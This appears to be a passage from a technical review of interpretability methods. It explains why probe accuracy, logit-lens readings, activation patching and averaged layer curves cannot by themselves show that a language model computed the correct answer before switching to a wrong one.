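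Huang and Chang removed one of the two objects in a picture, then copied the hidden state of the remaining object from the original picture into the altered one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the copied object was present in both pictures. Probes decoded the count poorly from the objects' positions in those layers. In the last layers, the probes decoded it with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the state no longer had any effect. The pattern held in 20 pairs of pictures.

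The CLS token showed the other kind of gap. Probes could decode the count from it by the middle layers, but copying its state changed the answer only in the last layers. Until then, attention was probably bringing in information from the objects' positions, which could overwrite the copied count. Someone using probe accuracy alone would have overlooked the effect of the object positions on the answer in the middle layers and overestimated it in the last layers.

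### What a truth probe and an output probe detect

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers often detects whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. They give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but the model has a strong association between Obama and Chicago. If it says an unfamiliar person was born in Portland, it may have no such association.

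Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the output changed. A large change meant the answer depended on an association with the name. In Llama-3-8B, existing detectors distinguished wrong answers without such an association from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For wrong answers based on an association, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69.

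The result partly follows from this sorting, which selects errors that depend on the name at least as strongly as the average correct answer does. But it still shows that a high score on a mixture of errors can hide a failure on the most plausible ones. "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is probably an error of this kind, and a probe that responds to recall could score it as highly as "Canberra".

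A probe that works in an early layer can also fail on other kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. On statements with "not", however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

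A probe with an AUROC of zero separates true statements from false ones perfectly, but with the labels reversed. The early probes probably detected whether the city and the country belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both affirmative and negated statements. Truth also became decodable later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting several cities. A truth probe that succeeds at an early layer may therefore have detected only one of the things that determine whether a statement is true.

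Training probes differently can even reverse which of two kinds of failed solution looks closer to correct from the same hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of failed solution by Qwen3-8B. In the first, one step made a correct answer practically unreachable. In the second, the model could still have recovered. A probe trained on whether final answers were right gave the first kind a higher score than the second in 76% of random pairs. A probe with a different training design did so in 40%.

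It is also unclear whether the output probe detects a decision or just the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this for similar probes in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Their models reasoned in writing about problems with several possible answers, often naming a wrong candidate before the right one. Immediately before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate with 96.6% accuracy. Another probe, trained on the same states to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

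The result depends on the setting. In Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice exam questions and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate.

When a model answers immediately, its final answer is also the next token, so an output probe at the last prompt position can't distinguish deciding on an answer from preparing to write it. The probe's peak at layer 25 could show where the model prepares the token, even if other parts of the model had determined the answer much earlier.

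### Computations that run side by side

Two groups of components can compute different answers at the same time, in different directions of the same hidden state in the residual stream. The correct answer can therefore appear in an earlier layer without the model following a single line of thought that first reaches that answer and then rejects it.

In the ostrich example, one group might count the legs in the picture between layers 8 and 15, while another retrieves the usual number for a bird between layers 8 and 25. The true count would peak first because counting takes fewer layers. Both groups would have started at the same layer, and the second may never have received the first group's result. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar division in five models, with one pathway supporting what is in the picture and another supporting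 objects that aren't there.

Neighbouring layers may also repeat each other's computations. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) corrupted the input to six Pythia models and then restored the hidden state at one layer at a time. Within broad groups of layers, restoring any one of many layers could bring back the correct answer, with no steady trend from one layer to the next. The paper interprets this as many layers each making a noisy estimate of the same quantity. Neighbouring states share most of their content, so the experiment doesn't prove that each layer repeats the computation, but it also gives no reason to treat layer 15 as a separate step from layer 14.

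Information is also spread over many positions and moves between them. Laubrock copied hidden states between versions of a model from before and after post-training. From the middle layers on, the states at positions after the statement carried the improvement in judging negated statements. In earlier layers, the positions of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. As in the word-recall task, a late rise at the last position may therefore reflect information arriving there rather than being computed there.

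### Averages that hide different orders

A probe's accuracy at each layer is an average over many questions. Consider 100 errors that fall into two equal groups. The table shows the layers from which each probe gives the right prediction:

| Errors | Model's wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 errors | From layer 5 | From layer 15 |
| 50 errors | From layer 25 | Never |
| Accuracy over all 100 | 50% from layer 5, 100% from layer 25 | 50% from layer 15 |

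The ground-truth curve peaks at layer 15 and the output curve at layer 25, as we might expect if the model found the correct answer first and then replaced it with the wrong one. But the correct answer does not become decodable before the wrong one in any of the 100 errors. In the first group it becomes decodable ten layers after the wrong answer, and in the second it never does.

Predictions settle at very different depths. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used the tuned lens to track a 12-layer model's predictions across layers. After "Abraham", the token "Lincoln" was the top prediction from the first layer. In another text, "moon" overtook "planet" only in the second-to-last layer, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" became the top prediction only in the last layer. Averaging over about 200,000 tokens doesn't show these differences, because average accuracy rose gradually from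 9% to 39%.

Sometimes the logit lens favours the wrong answer in the middle layers and the correct one in the late layers. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes such cases, using 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in an element that reverses the answer, such as a negation. If the order of layers were a timeline of reasoning, the model in these cases would have "known" the wrong answer and then decided to give the correct one.

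Averages of causal effects have the same weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured how much individual connections between components of GPT-2 small contributed to the output. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection that matters on average can matter much less for a particular prompt.

To examine the order within a single error, researchers can record the earliest layer from which each probe stays correct. Individual readings are noisy, so they should retrain the probes several times and check that the order is stable. They should also report how many errors follow each order, including those in which the correct answer never becomes decodable.

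### What each kind of evidence permits

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) separates claims about association, claims about the effect of a change, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, that shows refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer alters how often the model refuses, the layer can affect refusal under the conditions tested, but the model may have other mechanisms for refusing, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of request.

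For the example with peaks at layers 15 and 25, the same reasoning gives these limits:

| Evidence | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ground-truth probe succeeds at layer 15 | This kind of probe can decode the correct answer there | Whether the model uses it |
| The ground-truth probe reliably peaks before the output probe | On average, the correct answer is easiest to decode at an earlier layer | Whether single answers change from right to wrong |
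| Adding the probe's direction changes the answer | The direction can influence the output on the prompts tested | Whether the model normally relies on it |
| Removing the direction changes the answer | The output depends on something along that direction | Whether that something is the truth |
| Copying a state from another run changes the answer | The state at that layer and position carries something that affects the output | Which property it carries, and whether there are other routes |

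A failed intervention needs to be interpreted as carefully as a successful one, because later layers may have restored the original signal or the change may have been too small. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but adding small amounts of the probe's direction to the hidden state had no consistent effect on the answers. The largest addition was 8.6% of the hidden state's typical length.

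Conclusions drawn from successful patching also rest on assumptions. *Position* (2026) points out that a patch might activate a route the model doesn't normally use, and that the chosen components may not include every route that matters. So copying in a state that encodes "three legs" could produce the answer "3" even if the model's own encoding of the number didn't influence its ordinary reply.

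The claim that a model knew the answer and then decided otherwise implies that, in that particular run, the model would have answered correctly if its later layers had not changed the answer. Removing the suspected late components, as in the test for late suppression, checks only part of this. Researchers would also have to remove the encoding of the correct answer at layer 15 and check whether those late components still produce the wrong one. If they do, the wrong answer was not a revision of the right one.
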